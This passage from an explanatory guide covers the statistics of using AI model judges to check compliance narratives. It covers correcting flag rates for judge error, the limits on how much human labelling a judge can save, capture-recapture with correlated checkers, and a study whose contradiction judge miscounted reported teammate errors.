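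If the company also confirms or rejects all 135 flags, it will know the number of defects among the flagged narratives and have to estimate only the number among the rest. It can also mix a few flagged narratives into the sample without marking them, so that the reader doesn't expect everything to be sound.

The share of passed narratives with a defect follows from figures the company may already have. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relation, which in the terms used here is:

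defect rate among passed narratives = defect rate before checking × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − share flagged)

With the assumed figures, this is 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.865, or about 1.2%. A supplier that quotes both a high detection rate and a low defect rate among passed items is therefore giving the same evidence twice, if both come from the same test. The defect rate among passed items also depends on how many defects there were to begin with. If only ten of the 1,000 narratives had a defect, the same checker would leave two among the 893 it passed, or about 0.2%, even though its detection rate had not changed.

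### Correcting the share of flags

The third method starts from the share of narratives flagged and corrects it for the checker's known error rates. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges:

estimated defect rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the assumed figures, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. Small errors in the false alarm rate make the estimate much less accurate, as the table shows.

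| Detection rate used | False alarm rate used | Estimated defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 8% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 78% | 10% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 10% | 5.8% |

If the false alarm rate is really 8%, the company has about 76 defective narratives instead of 50, and the checker missed about 15 of them. By contrast, an error of two points in the detection rate barely matters. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that, for a related method, the relative effect of the two errors depends on how common failures are. Here, with 19 sound narratives for every defective one, a small error in the false alarm rate matters 19 times as much as an equal error in the detection rate.

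People have to measure both rates by checking narratives by hand. Suppose they check 50 defective narratives and 200 sound ones, and the checker flags 40 of the defective ones and 20 of the sound ones. This split is close to the best way to divide 250 narratives, according to Lee and colleagues' rule. Their margin-of-error formula then puts the defect rate between zero and about 11%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate.

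Uncertainty about the checker's error rates can change a decision. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, and the test allows for this uncertainty. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of its narratives have a defect. If it knew the checker's error rates exactly, it would need a flagged share below about 15%, and its 13.5% would pass. With rates estimated from the 250 hand-checked narratives, the cut-off drops to about 13.2%, so the company narrowly fails to show that its defect rate is below 10%.

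Reusing error rates measured elsewhere is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma about 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with another, and the margins of error excluded a tie in both cases. Both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's, so one set of rates could not fit both models.

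A company that switches to a new drafting model therefore can't assume that the checker's old error rates still apply, even if the checker hasn't changed. A different share of defects is less of a problem, because Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when defects are more common in the hand-checked set than in the narratives at large, provided that the checker's error rates for each kind of narrative are the same in both.

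### How much reading a checker can save

With the assumed rates, the correction gives a less precise estimate than not using the checker at all. If people read 250 narratives drawn at random and found defects in 5% of them, they could put the company's defect rate at roughly 3% to 8%, a much narrower range than zero to 11%. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven AI judges improved on human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 mini did improve on human labels alone on an easier set of questions.

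Better methods use the hand-checked narratives both to measure the checker and to estimate the defect rate directly. Shen and colleagues estimate all three rates together from a few human labels and many judge labels, while keeping the judge's error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping items by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as 30% when human labels were few.

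These gains are useful but modest, since a 9% reduction is worth about as much as 10% more human labels. If the judge's true error rates lie outside the permitted range, the method can also produce errors that more data won't fix.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any such method can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Their proof applies when verdicts are yes-or-no, the items people label are chosen at random, and the method is right on average. The assumed chain meets the accuracy condition, because 95% of its narratives are sound and the checker judges only 89.5% of them correctly.

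The saving for a particular checker depends on ρ, here the correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

greatest value of one human label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The assumed checker has a correlation of about 0.45, so reading 100 narratives and running the checker on all the others gives an estimate no more precise than reading 125 narratives without the checker.

High agreement does not guarantee that a checker saves any reading. A checker that flagged 50 of the 1,000 narratives at random would save none, yet it would report the correct defect rate of 5% and agree with the truth about 90.5% of the time.

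The limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than the original task. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the saving in labels exceeded half only when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. A checker that found 99% of defects and wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound narratives could make each label as informative as almost ten labels used without it. A model is unlikely to be that accurate on vague wording, but a program that compares dates might be.

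### Comparing two checkers

A company with two checkers can try to estimate how many errors both missed from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the lake probably holds few unmarked fish. Eick and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as a catch.

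If the checkers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects and share *m* of them, then:

estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Each of the two assumed checkers finds 40 defects. If their errors were unrelated, they would have 32 defects in common, and the estimated total would be 50, which is correct. With an error correlation of 0.4, they have 35.2 in common, and the estimate falls to 45.5. Together they find 44.8, so the company would conclude that they missed less than one defect, when they actually missed 5.2.

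| Error correlation | Defects both find | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 33.6 | 47.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 35.2 | 45.5 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 37.6 | 42.6 | 0.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

When the checkers are more alike, they miss more errors between them, but the method's estimate of missed errors goes down. Two copies of the same checker would flag the same errors, so the estimate would be zero however many they had missed.

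*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, uses this formula and assumes the reviewers are independent. It calculates that two tools that each find 55% of defects would together find 79.8%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would find about 70%.

People also have to remove the false flags and decide when two flags describe the same defect before using the formula. If the company put all 135 flags from each checker into the formula, and false alarms had the same correlation, it would estimate about 230 defects.

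The method would work better if a person using the source evidence made the second "catch", because a person's mistakes should have less in common with a model's. Even then, some defects are hard for anyone to find, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum than as an estimate. The test with complementary claims also gives a minimum, and it doesn't require independent checkers.

### A judge that counted reports as errors

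All these estimates assume that the checker counts the right thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, the study of the trip-planning agents, shows how a whole result can depend on that assumption. Its first version, published in June 2026, reported that the rate of false statements rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when agents could read everything their teammates wrote. The author, Carson Rodrigues, called this contamination but has since withdrawn the claim.

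The first runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody could re-score those runs. A later run saved the agents' full outputs, and in that run the original judge's error rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when agents shared their work. In October, three models from different companies reread 1,832 saved outputs and separated wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to someone else.

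Sharing made almost no difference to the rate for values that agents stated as their own, changing it by −0.021, with a margin of error from −0.046 to +0.004. One agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Of the 50 outputs by teammates who had read its messages, 49 reported the wrong city as another agent's claim and one gave the right city. The teammates had noticed the conflict, and the original judge had marked them down for mentioning it.

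The correction is uncertain because it rests on ten trials with sharing, and no person has yet checked the new labels. In later trials, sharing lowered the rate by 0.051 when two Claude judges both had to count an error, and raised it by 0.016 when one judge was enough.

A compliance department could make the original mistake when it compares an old chain with a new one. If the new chain's flags quote more faulty sentences, a judge that looks for faulty sentences will give it a worse score for finding more defects. Correcting both scores with the same error rates would not help, because the judge's false alarm rate would differ between the chains, as it did in Fiedler's comparison. Reading a few dozen of the flagged outputs would probably expose the problem, since reading 50 outputs led Rodrigues to doubt the result. The department should also keep the full outputs so that it can re-score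 them, which cost only US$2.71 in October.

### Failures that no rate covers

None of these rates covers the three late removals. Neither seeds in the narratives nor a person rereading the narratives against the policy would reveal them. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* has a similar limit, because its answer key covers only breaches of the rules the researchers had coded.

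Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 other controls had failures that showed only in records nobody had supplied. The chain would then deal with about 32 of 80 defects, or 40%, but every estimate would still be about 65%.

The company can find failures that the whole chain misses only by looking outside it. Each quarter, it could choose a few controls and have someone collect the original records, without consulting the models' list of documents, and perform the controls again. Security incidents, complaints and outside auditors' findings are also useful, though they arrive late. For each incident, complaint or finding, someone should work out whether the chain missed evidence it was given or never received it.

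A seed can help if the company puts it in the evidence. For example, someone could add a fictitious late removal to a copy of the ticket log and see whether it reaches the summary. If it doesn't, the reason may be that no stage reads the log. But this method can only test records that someone has already thought of.

### What to record and when to measure again

The company should record counts as well as percentages. Finding 4 of 5 seeds and 40 of 50 both give 80%, but the second is much better evidence.

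| What to record | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|
| Narratives checked, flagged and passed | The share flagged |
| Flags that people confirmed or rejected | False alarms, and how many flags are right |
| Seeds planted and found, by type of defect and by stage | Detection at each stage and end to end |
| Passed narratives reread, and defects found in them | Misses |
| True flags kept in the summary, and those acted on | Losses after the checker |
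| Known defects that both checkers missed | Error correlation |
| Types of record that nobody compared with the narratives | What the rates leave out |
| Versions of the models, prompts, policy and document index, and the batch size | Whether old rates still apply |

Fiedler advises anyone who reports such results to say whether they are raw or corrected, give the judge's error rates with margins of error, and make a weaker claim when the judge is poor. One warning sign is a small gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The correction divides by this gap, so a smaller gap magnifies any error in the rates. For the assumed checker, the gap is 0.70.

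The company should measure again after any change to the checking model, its prompt or the drafting model. When a policy changes, the company also needs new seeds for the affected rules. A new document index or batch size can change which errors the checker detects.

Norman and colleagues warn that hosting companies sometimes update models without notice, and their own tests of 21 judges covered only five weeks. A company that uses a hosted model can check for such changes by running the same set of narratives with known answers every month. With 50 defective narratives in the set, it would probably notice a fall in detection from 80% to 60%, but could easily miss a fall to 75%.
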